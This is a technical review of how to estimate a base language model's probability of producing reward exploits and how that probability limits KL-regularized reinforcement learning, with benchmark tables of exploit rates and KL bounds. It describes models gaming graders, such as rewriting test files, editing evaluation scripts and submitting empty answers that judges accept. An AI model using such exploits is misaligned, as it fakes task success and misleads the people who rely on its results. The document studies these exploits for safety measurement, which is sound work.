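# Estimating how likely a base language model is to produce reward exploits, and what that limits in KL-regularized training

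## Base models, reward exploits and rare outputs

A reward exploit is an output that earns a high reward during training without doing the intended task. Developers improve language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program or a second model scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, training can make outputs that use the flaw more likely too. Whether and how soon this happens depends partly on how often the model produced such outputs before training. For many exploits, that starting probability is too small to measure by sampling outputs and counting, so researchers have turned to estimation methods from fields that deal with rare failures. The starting probability also affects how far training can go when it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

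That starting model is the *base model*. Many papers use the term only for a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any fixed model whose output probabilities are being studied, whatever its earlier training. The broader definition suits reinforcement learning, which often starts from an instruction-tuned model.

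### How a model assigns a probability to an output

A language model writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of one. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The sampling program draws one token, appends it, and repeats until the output ends. The probability that the base model $\pi_0$ gives to a whole output $y$ of $n$ tokens, for a prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

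$$\pi_0(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Anyone who can run the model and read its token probabilities can compute this number exactly for any given text. Computing it for a behaviour is harder, because a behaviour covers many texts. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which by Yang and colleagues' count allows about 10^47 different ten-token sequences. That is too many for anyone to add up the probabilities of all the sequences that share some property.

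An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token of a 300-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.9^300, or about 2 × 10^-14. Even an ordinary answer is therefore very unlikely word for word, and a behaviour that appears once in a million answers may be spread across tens of millions of different texts.

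Temperature is a sampling setting that changes token probabilities. The sampling program divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. At temperature 1, the model's own probabilities apply. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) treats this as direct sampling from the model. Lower temperatures favour tokens that were already likely, and in the limit of zero the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. If the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and an exploit starts with the second, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of that token from 1% to about 0.01%. An exploit probability is therefore meaningful only for a stated prompt and temperature.

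A model that gives a harmless answer under greedy decoding can still give a harmful one when sampled many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The larger figures warrant some caution because the researchers used a judge model to classify answers as harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of requests as having at least one harmful answer after 10,000 draws.

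### Proxy rewards and exploits

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a proxy reward as a function that assigns a real number to each sequence of tokens a model outputs. The reward is a proxy because it measures something that can differ from what developers want. For example, they may use passing a set of tests as a proxy for correct code, or a judge model's approval as a proxy for a right answer.

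Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, describe reward hacking as exploiting imperfections or loopholes in the reward signal to get high reward without accomplishing the task. A reward exploit is a single output of that kind. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts the exploits of tool-using models into six categories:

- taking answers from leaked metadata
- tampering with the code that does the evaluation
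- forging intermediate steps
- feeding a parser output that is valid but empty
- tailoring the answer to the visible checks
- disrupting the evaluation so that it cannot score the work

Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining, exploited in 0.6% of runs. The gap suggests that reinforcement learning increases exploits, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the two models differ in their entire post-training.

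The running example is an invented coding task. The model receives a programming problem and a test file, and writes a 300-token answer. The grader runs the test file and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. It doesn't check whether the tests have been changed, so an answer can pass by rewriting them to accept anything. At temperature 1, the base model does this in one in a million answers, so the exploit probability is p = 10^-6.

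Real graders have had similar loopholes. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the grader accepted the model's own test function as long as it ran without an error. Once this exploit emerged in training without any added restraint, the exploit rate reached 49.8%.

### How training amplifies a rare exploit

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, draws a group of answers to each prompt and scores them. It calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If one answer in a group of eight earns the reward, its advantage is about 2.5. If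 six earn it, each has an advantage of about 0.5. Training therefore strongly reinforces an exploit on a problem that the model otherwise fails. This makes the exploit more likely to appear in later groups, and training reinforces it again each time it appears and scores above the group's average.

Training cannot directly reinforce an exploit that the model never produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with judge models that accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{", as correct. Their base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of 14 such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. At 256 answers per training step, that averages fewer than 0.03 exploits per step, even if the judge accepts all 14 patterns. When they trained the model against a judge with known weaknesses, only five of 76,800 answers showed a pattern, and none of the patterns became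 common. They then used fine-tuning to teach the model the patterns, including each in 0.3% to 4% of the training examples. Exploitation followed in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems.

Those runs were small, and a rate that is negligible over 76,800 answers may matter in a longer run. In the running example, a test of 10,000 answers has about a 1% chance of containing at least one rewritten test file. A training run that samples ten million answers to similar problems should contain about ten, even if training has not yet changed the rate. A developer can therefore find no exploits when testing a model and still encounter them in training.

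However, a higher initial exploit rate does not guarantee that exploits will become common sooner. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that some models with a higher initial rate took longer to reach the point where half their outputs were exploits. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt, and chance. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models learned to exploit flawed graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

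According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems mostly found exploits through random exploration, while recent models often reason about how the evaluation works and then act on that reasoning. The definition of p covers both cases, provided the output includes the reasoning tokens. But p may be far higher for a model that reasons its way to an exploit than for one that has to find it by chance.

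### KL divergence and the penalty for moving away

To say how far training has moved a model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model $\pi$ and a base model $\pi_0$ it is the average log-ratio of their output probabilities, taken over the trained model's outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

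The KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Take the running example and sort all answers into two outcomes, exploit and no exploit. The base model's probabilities are 0.000001 and 0.999999. Suppose training has brought both to 0.5. Then

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.000001} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.999999} \approx 6.56 - 0.35 = 6.21 \text{ nats.}$$

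The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Averaging over the base model's outputs instead gives only 0.69 nats for the same pair, because the base model almost never produces the outcome for which the two models' probabilities differ by the largest factor.

The two-outcome sum gives a lower bound on the divergence even though real outputs have far more than two outcomes. Yang and colleagues split the divergence between two language models into this sum plus terms that measure how the model has shifted probability among the exploits and among the other outputs. Those terms cannot be negative, so a 50% exploit rate here requires a divergence of at least 6.21 nats. The divergence of a whole output is also the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so 6.21 nats over 300 tokens averages about 0.02 nats per token. A small average change per token can therefore raise the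 exploit rate from one in a million to 50%.

Many training methods charge for this movement. KL-regularized optimization looks for the model that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward and β sets the price of each nat. The textbook reason, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is to keep the model in the region that the reward model's training covered and where the quality of its language is known. Only the size of β relative to the reward matters, a point that *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) builds into its notation: doubling every reward favours the same model as halving β. The penalty also becomes infinite if the trained model produces anything to which the base model gives probability zero.

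Suppose the base model never solves the example problem honestly, so that rewriting the tests is its only source of reward. Moving to a 50% exploit rate then increases reward by 0.5. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the 6.21 nats is 0.62, so the move lowers J, but at β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.31, so the move raises J. The model that maximizes J has an exact formula that includes p.

Raising β can suppress useful learning along with reward exploits. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so most of the useful learning was lost too. Limits that follow from β also don't apply to training without a KL penalty, such as the runs in which Lyu and colleagues set it to zero.

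### Estimating what sampling cannot see

Importance sampling draws from a second distribution that produces the event more often, and weights each draw by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the second. The cross-entropy method searches for a good second distribution by repeatedly fitting it to weighted samples of the event or of outputs close to it. Splitting divides the path to the event into stages that are each more likely than the event itself, copies the samples that reach each stage, and tracks the probability each copy represents.

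These methods come from physics, reliability engineering and operations research, where researchers used them to study molecules crossing energy barriers, components failing and queues overflowing. Such problems often have a measure that tracks how close the system is to failure, such as the length of a queue. Rewriting a test file has no obvious measure of this kind, since the tests are either intact or not.

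Researchers have become interested in applying these methods to language models mostly because of worries about deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, enough for a one-in-a-million behaviour to occur thousands of times a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) is likewise motivated by large-scale use and safety-critical systems. Reflecting these concerns, most test events are toxic or harmful texts, or keywords whose true probability researchers can check by other means. The main exception is work by the research group EleutherAI, which applied importance sampling to exploits of coding graders.

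| Work | Kind of method | Test events |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Importance sampling, tuned by the cross-entropy method | Harmful, sycophantic and hallucinated answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Splitting | Toxic stories and other safety tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Importance sampling | Chosen tokens and combinations of them; profanity |
| Dorman and colleagues | Sampling from reweighted distributions | Hard-to-read stories; unusually likely or unlikely text |
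| Parulekar and Liu | Splitting | A chosen next token, over random inputs |
| EleutherAI | Importance sampling | Exploits of flawed coding graders |

The exception is discouraging for absolute estimates. EleutherAI trained a model on examples of exploits and compared importance-sampling estimates with plain counts at several checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was 3.0 × 10^-9, while the counted rate was 2.9 × 10^-4. The count was based on only a few exploits, but sampling noise cannot explain a gap of five orders of magnitude. EleutherAI's second distribution began each answer with reasoning about how to cheat, whereas most of the early exploits it examined came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code.

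## Defining the exploit event and counting samples

An exploit probability is the probability of a set of outputs, so someone first has to decide which outputs belong to the set. That set is the exploit event, E. Yang and colleagues specify an event for a fixed prompt by a yes-or-no function Φ of the complete output. The exploit probability is then the average of Φ over the base model's outputs:

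$$p = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[y \in E] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[\Phi(y)]$$

Two researchers who define E differently can get values of p that are orders of magnitude apart for the same model, without either making a mistake.

### The prompt, the settings and the list of exploits

The formula is for a single prompt, x, but most published rates are averages over many prompts. EleutherAI, for example, averages over all the coding problems that share a type of exploit. An average of 10^-6 over 1,000 problems could mean that every problem has a probability of 10^-6, or that one problem has a probability of 10^-3 and the rest have a probability of zero. In the second case, the exploit would soon be sampled in training on that one problem. Rates also depend on the wording of the prompt. EleutherAI put hints about the loophole into its problem descriptions, written to look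 like specifications, logs or error messages, so its rates apply to prompts with such hints.

Sampling settings also differ between studies. Lyu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 without excluding any tokens. Thaman used temperature 0.7 for most models and the providers' default settings for reasoning models. Some sampling programs discard the least likely tokens at each step. If an exploit can only begin with a discarded token, its probability under that setting is zero, so sampling cannot estimate its probability in a training run that keeps the token. An estimate meant to predict training should use the training run's sampling settings.

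A grader often has several loopholes, and E can cover one of them or all the known ones together. The probability of the union is at least that of the most likely exploit and at most the sum of all their probabilities. It is the right quantity for judging whether a training run will produce any known exploit, but it can hide large differences between exploits. At EleutherAI's first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts produced one exploit of each of two types and none of the other types.

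The definition also depends on the grader, because an output is an exploit only if it earns the reward. Lyu and colleagues submitted a lone "{" as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. One judge model accepted it on 63% of them, while the model that judge was fine-tuned from accepted it on 13%. If a base model writes "{" equally often under both judges, its exploit probability is almost five times higher under the first.

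The probability p leaves out exploits that nobody has listed. It is therefore a lower bound on the probability of all exploits, and an upper confidence limit on p doesn't bound the probability of the unlisted ones. EleutherAI warns that an unlisted exploit may be likelier than the listed ones, and Lyu and colleagues expect that larger models may find patterns that their detectors don't cover. Some evidence suggests that training finds exploits people wouldn't list. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), reinforcement learning in a simulated society rediscovered regulatory loopholes that institutions had since closed, although nobody had told the model to look for loopholes. The loopholes it found were also more novel than those found by search methods that leave the model's weights unchanged.

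### Testing whether an output is an exploit

The simplest way to identify exploits is a reward threshold, which counts every output whose reward exceeds some value. This fails in the running example because a correct program also earns a reward of 1. A threshold works only where no honest solution can succeed. Thaman describes one benchmark built that way, ImpossibleBench, where any output that passes the tests must be an exploit.

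A language-model judge can assess whether an output does the task, even when the exploit is hard to describe in code, but the judge's prompt and cutoff become part of the definition of E. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores harmfulness as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted outputs that scored 0.75 or more. With a cutoff of 0.5, they would have counted the same outputs plus any that scored 0.5.

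*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared judges with other detection methods on 154 hard programming problems. The models worked in a folder where they could read and edit the test files, and people reviewed the solutions that any automatic method had flagged. On problems with a clear right answer, GPT-5 as judge missed no known exploit and made one false accusation, mistaking a legitimate solution for a heuristic because the code contained an adjustable parameter. On problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, it made two false accusations and missed two exploits, but the reviewers thought its view was arguable in most of these cases.

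The third option is to run a second, sound grader that the model cannot see, and to count outputs that pass the flawed grader but fail the sound one. EleutherAI defines exploits this way. The method needs no list of exploits, so it can catch ones that nobody anticipated. However, it also counts unintentional mistakes. If the flawed grader has too few tests, a program with an ordinary bug can pass it and fail the sound grader. EleutherAI found that such programs made up many of the apparent exploits in an early training run. It later excluded two of its ten test types from its main analyses because apparent exploits of those types often came from poor code.

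Gabor and colleagues found both kinds of error when they held back up to ten tests per problem. In 435 runs, four legitimate solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Conversely, three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed every test, visible and hidden, because the tests covered the problem poorly. Gemini once edited the testing script but also wrote a correct program. A comparison of graders doesn't count that run as an exploit, since the program does the task, but a check for edited files does. Training would reinforce the edit along with the program.

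Combining tests can remove many of these errors. Lyu and colleagues count an output as exploitation in training only if it matches a listed pattern, a rule-based checker finds the answer wrong, and the judge accepts it. Because this method relies on a list of known patterns, it misses new exploits. For the running example, a reasonable test would require that the answer changed the test file and that its program fails the original tests, but this would miss any exploit that leaves the test file unchanged.

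### When most flagged outputs are errors

Suppose a test flags a share r of real exploits and wrongly flags a share f of all other outputs. The share of outputs that it flags, m, is then

$$m = r\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the same relation for the accuracy scores that judges give to models. With p = 10^-6, a test that catches every exploit and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other outputs flags a fraction m ≈ 1.01 × 10^-4 of all outputs. In ten million outputs, it would flag about ten exploits and 1,000 false alarms, so about 99% of the flagged outputs would be errors and the count would overstate p by a factor of about 100.

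Missed exploits distort this kind of estimate less than false positives do. A test that catches half of the exploits halves the first term, whereas the second term doesn't shrink with p. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for harmful posts on Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. They therefore tune their labelling prompts to minimize false positives while still catching a minimum share of violations.

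If r and f are known, solving the equation for p removes the bias:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Fiedler shows that it becomes unstable when r − f is small, as with a judge that barely separates right from wrong. For rare exploits it is unreliable even with a good judge, because the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. In the example, m is 1.01 × 10^-4 and f is 1.00 × 10^-4. Estimating p to within 10% would require knowing f to within 0.1%, which takes about 10^10 outputs with known labels. Checking the flagged outputs a second time, by hand or with a stricter program, takes far less work. For ten million outputs, this second pass requires about 1,010 checks and leaves the ten real exploits.

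Importance sampling does not remove the problem. If a proposal produces the exploit half the time and otherwise produces ordinary answers in the base model's proportions, each exploit has an importance weight of 2 × 10^-6 and each ordinary answer has a weight of about 2. In 10,000 draws, the 5,000 exploits contribute a total weight of 0.01. A single false alarm among the ordinary answers contributes 2, which is 200 times as much. The estimate would then consist almost entirely of error, even though a researcher checking the flagged draws would find almost only real exploits.

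A proposal can raise the share of errors further. If researchers fit it to outputs that the test flagged under plain sampling, 99% of its examples are false alarms, so it learns mainly to produce more false alarms and may miss the real exploits entirely. Error rates measured on the base model's outputs also may not hold for the proposal's outputs. In Fiedler's study, one judge had an r − f of 0.09 on biology answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Dobi and colleagues deal with a related problem by measuring r and f on a subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample, and by sending the detections that most influence the estimate to human experts.

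### How many samples counting needs

Plain sampling draws N outputs from the base model and divides the number of exploits by N. With a test that makes no errors, the result is unbiased, and its variance is p(1 − p)/N. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, divide the standard deviation by p to get the relative error:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Np is the expected number of exploits in the sample, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 exploits, however rare they are. Rarer exploits take more outputs to find. At p = 10^-6, finding 100 exploits takes about 10^8 outputs, or 30 billion tokens at 300 tokens each. At p = 10^-9, it takes about 10^11 outputs. Ten exploits give a relative error of about 32%, which is enough to estimate the order of magnitude and takes about 10^7 outputs at p = 10^-6.

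The formula depends on the exploit only through its probability. Beck and Zuev consider this the method's main strength. An exploit that takes a million different forms is no harder to count than an equally likely one that always uses the same words, whereas a proposal distribution can easily miss some of the forms. Researchers therefore check other estimators against plain counts wherever counting is feasible.

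When a sample contains only a few exploits, the estimated rate has a wide confidence interval. EleutherAI's two exploits in about 10,000 attempts give a 95% interval from roughly 2 × 10^-5 to 7 × 10^-4, a thirtyfold range. Lyu and colleagues' 19 hits in 174,760 answers give a narrower one, from about 7 × 10^-5 to 1.7 × 10^-4. But those answers came from 21,845 problems with eight answers each, so they provide a good estimate of the average rate across problems but very little information about the rate on any single problem.

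When the count is zero, the estimated relative error is undefined, but the sample still gives an upper limit. The probability of seeing no exploit in N independent outputs is (1 − p)^N. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. In the running example, 10,000 clean outputs give a limit of 3 × 10^-4, which is 300 times the true value. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 10^-6, a developer would need three million outputs without an exploit, and even then p could lie anywhere between zero and the limit.

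The limit holds only if the test catches every exploit. If it catches a share r, the limit rises to about 3/(rN). *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with transaction agents. For such a judge, 10,000 outputs with no detected exploits give a limit of 1.5 × 10^-3 instead of 3 × 10^-4. The paper adds that without independent human labels, a judge's rate of zero cannot bound the true rate, because r would be unknown.

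The same rule limits what an audit of the test can show. Lyu and colleagues' pattern detectors flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions, which is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 2.4 × 10^-4. That is more than twice the rate at which the detectors flagged the base model's answers, so the audit alone could not rule out that all 19 hits were errors. With so few hits, someone can read them all to check. Missed exploits are harder to rule out. Thaman checked 50 runs that the benchmark's rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but up to 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one.

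### What plain sampling has found

Angell and colleagues' repeated sampling of 313 harmful requests took 3.13 million answers per model. The results for all five models were:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
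| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not the rate of harmful answers. If the judge made no errors, a request with a harm probability of 3 × 10^-4 would have a 95% chance of being counted, and one with 10^-5 would have a chance of about 10%. The column is therefore roughly the share of requests with a harm probability above 10^-4. For each of the 26% of requests on which Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answer, the upper limit on that probability is still 3 × 10^-4.

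Small samples can also rank models incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but overtook it after about 1,000 answers per request. These numbers measure harmful answers to harmful requests, so they don't apply to reward exploits. Because such counting takes so much computation, Angell and colleagues turned to importance sampling.

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark measures reward exploits directly, and they occur often enough to estimate by plain sampling. The models do multi-step tasks with files and code, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each step has a standard version and a hard version. The hard version takes more work to complete honestly but offers the same opportunities to cheat.

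| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
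| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All of these models had already been through post-training, so the rates are not starting probabilities for that training. They would be starting probabilities for any further training of the same models. The benchmark also flags attempts to disrupt the grader, which are not reward exploits in the strict sense because they earn no credit.

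The measured zeros have an upper limit of 1.3%, and the results on the hard versions show how little a zero guarantees about other tasks. Differences between models with similar rates also mean little, because the confidence intervals are wide. DeepSeek-V3's 0.6%, for example, has an interval from 0.1% to 2.6%. Detection errors matter much less here than they would for a rare exploit. Three of the 50 flagged runs that Thaman audited were false alarms, and an error of 6% barely changes a rate of 13.9%. But the rules flagged 6.5% of runs on average, so they wrongly flag roughly 0.4% of honest ones. For an exploit with p = 10^-6, they would raise about 4,000 false alarms for every real case.

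Cost also limits which exploit rates can be measured. Measuring DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate to within 10% would take about 620 independent runs, and DeepSeek-V3's would take about 17,000. According to Thaman, a run on the leading commercial models costs $5 to $50. Even at $5 per run, the 10^8 runs needed to measure an exploit with p = 10^-6 to the same precision would cost $500 million.

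## How an exploit's probability limits KL-regularized training

An exact formula, which includes the exploit probability p, describes the model that KL-regularized training would produce if it optimized perfectly. A separate inequality limits how often any trained model can use the exploit when its KL divergence from the base model stays below a known value. A developer with an estimate of p can calculate both before training starts. Whether a real run finds the exploit at all depends on how many answers it samples.

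### The distribution that maximizes the objective

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, that means a probability distribution over outputs. To construct the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective J(π), multiply each output's probability under the base model π₀ by exp(r/β) and divide by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one:

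$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the reward-tilted distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no policy does better. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β ln(π\*/π₀) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\left[\ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\right].$$

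A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the only maximizer. Any other policy's objective value is lower by β times its KL divergence from π\*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π\* is the posterior. In this interpretation, a rare exploit is a hypothesis with a low prior probability but strong evidence, and β determines how strong that evidence is. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories, so the result also covers models that take many steps before they earn a reward.

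It is infeasible to compute Z by summing over every possible output, and estimating it requires the sampling methods described later. The share of exploits in π\* is easier to find because Z cancels.

### How β changes the odds of an exploit

Suppose that every exploit earns Δ more reward than every other output, and that the other outputs all earn the same. Under π\*, the total probability of the exploits is p times exp(Δ/β), and that of the other outputs is 1 − p, apart from a factor that both share. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of an exploit at the optimum, where q\* is the exploit rate:

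$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Exploits make up half of all outputs when β = Δ / ln((1 − p)/p). For Δ = 1, this β is about 0.145 if p = 10^-3, 0.072 if p = 10^-6 and 0.048 if p = 10^-9. Making the exploit a million times rarer, from p = 10^-3 to p = 10^-9, therefore lowers the threshold only by a factor of three.

| β | q\* for p = 10^-3 | q\* for p = 10^-6 | q\* for p = 10^-9 |
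|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.05 | more than 99.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% |
| 0.04 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% | 98.6% |

The share of exploits in the optimum's outputs changes abruptly around the threshold. With p = 10^-6, it rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062. At β = 0.04, even an exploit that the base model produces once in a billion answers makes up 98.6% of the optimum's outputs.

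Real rewards are rarely this uniform. If every exploit earns at least Δ more than every other output, the odds of an exploit rise by a factor of at least exp(Δ/β). If the difference is never more than Δ, they rise by at most that factor.

The formula can also be used to choose β. Dymetman suggests deriving β from a target success rate, since β itself is hard to interpret, and the same calculation works for a tolerable exploit rate. With Δ = 1 and p = 10^-6, keeping exploits to 1% of the optimal policy's outputs requires a β of at least 0.108. At that β, an honest solution with a base probability of 10^-3 could still rise to 91% of outputs on a problem without exploits. The penalty can therefore separate honest solutions from exploits when the honest solutions start out much more likely, but not when both start out equally rare.

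The assumption that exploits earn more than everything else fails on problems the model can solve honestly. In the running example, a correct program and a rewritten test file both earn a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. If the base model solves the problem honestly in 1% of answers, exploits make up only about one in 10,000 of the optimum's successes, however small β becomes. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, π\* approaches the base model conditioned on success, so failures disappear and successful outputs keep their relative probabilities. The high exploit rates in the table therefore apply to problems the model otherwise fails, and to graders that score the exploit above honest work.

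### A limit for every policy within D nats

A real run may stop long before it reaches π\*. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result in practice as stopping training once the divergence reaches the same value. A limit that depends only on the divergence applies however the model was trained.

The limit follows from the two-outcome sum, which never exceeds the full divergence. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive this from the data-processing inequality: grouping outcomes cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. If a trained model has exploit rate q and is within D nats of the base model, then

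$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le D.$$

The largest q that satisfies this is easy to find numerically. A simpler formula comes from splitting up the logarithms. The terms q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1 − q) ln(1 − p) is never negative, so the left-hand side is at least q ln(1/p) − ln 2. Rearranging gives

$$q \le \frac{D + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

For p = 10^-6 and D = 5, the limit is 5.69/13.8, or about 41%. The exact two-outcome calculation gives almost the same answer for these values, but the short formula is loose when D is small. At D = 0, the trained model is identical to the base model and produces an exploit once in a million outputs, yet the formula gives a limit of 5%.

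The last column of this table shows the limit when p is unknown. It comes from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which bounds how far training can increase a grader's average error. If the error is 1 on exploits and 0 on other outputs, the average error is the exploit rate, which can therefore rise by at most √(D/2). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) has a similar bound on reward gains, which reduces to the same expression for rewards between 0 and 1.

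| D, in nats | Exact limit on q for p = 10^-6 | Short formula | Limit on the increase without p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.7% | 22% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 12.3% | 71% |
| 5 | 41.1% | 41.2% | no limit |
| 10 | 76.3% | 77.4% | no limit |

Knowing p therefore helps a great deal, but it does not make a budget of several nats safe. The exact limit cannot be tightened, because some policy always reaches it. That policy scales up the probabilities of all exploits by one factor until they total q and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs by another, which makes the divergence equal the two-outcome sum.

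At q = 1, the policy exploits every time. It is the base model conditioned on E, so each exploit's probability rises by a factor of 1/p and the divergence is exactly ln(1/p). That is 6.9 nats for p = 10^-3, 13.8 for 10^-6 and 20.7 for 10^-9. Dymetman proves that no other policy whose outputs are always in E is closer to the base model. Occasional exploitation requires much less divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, approximate the divergence needed to raise a rare output's probability from p to a small α as α ln(α/p). For a 1% exploit rate from p = 10^-6, this gives 0.09 nats, close to the exact 0.08.

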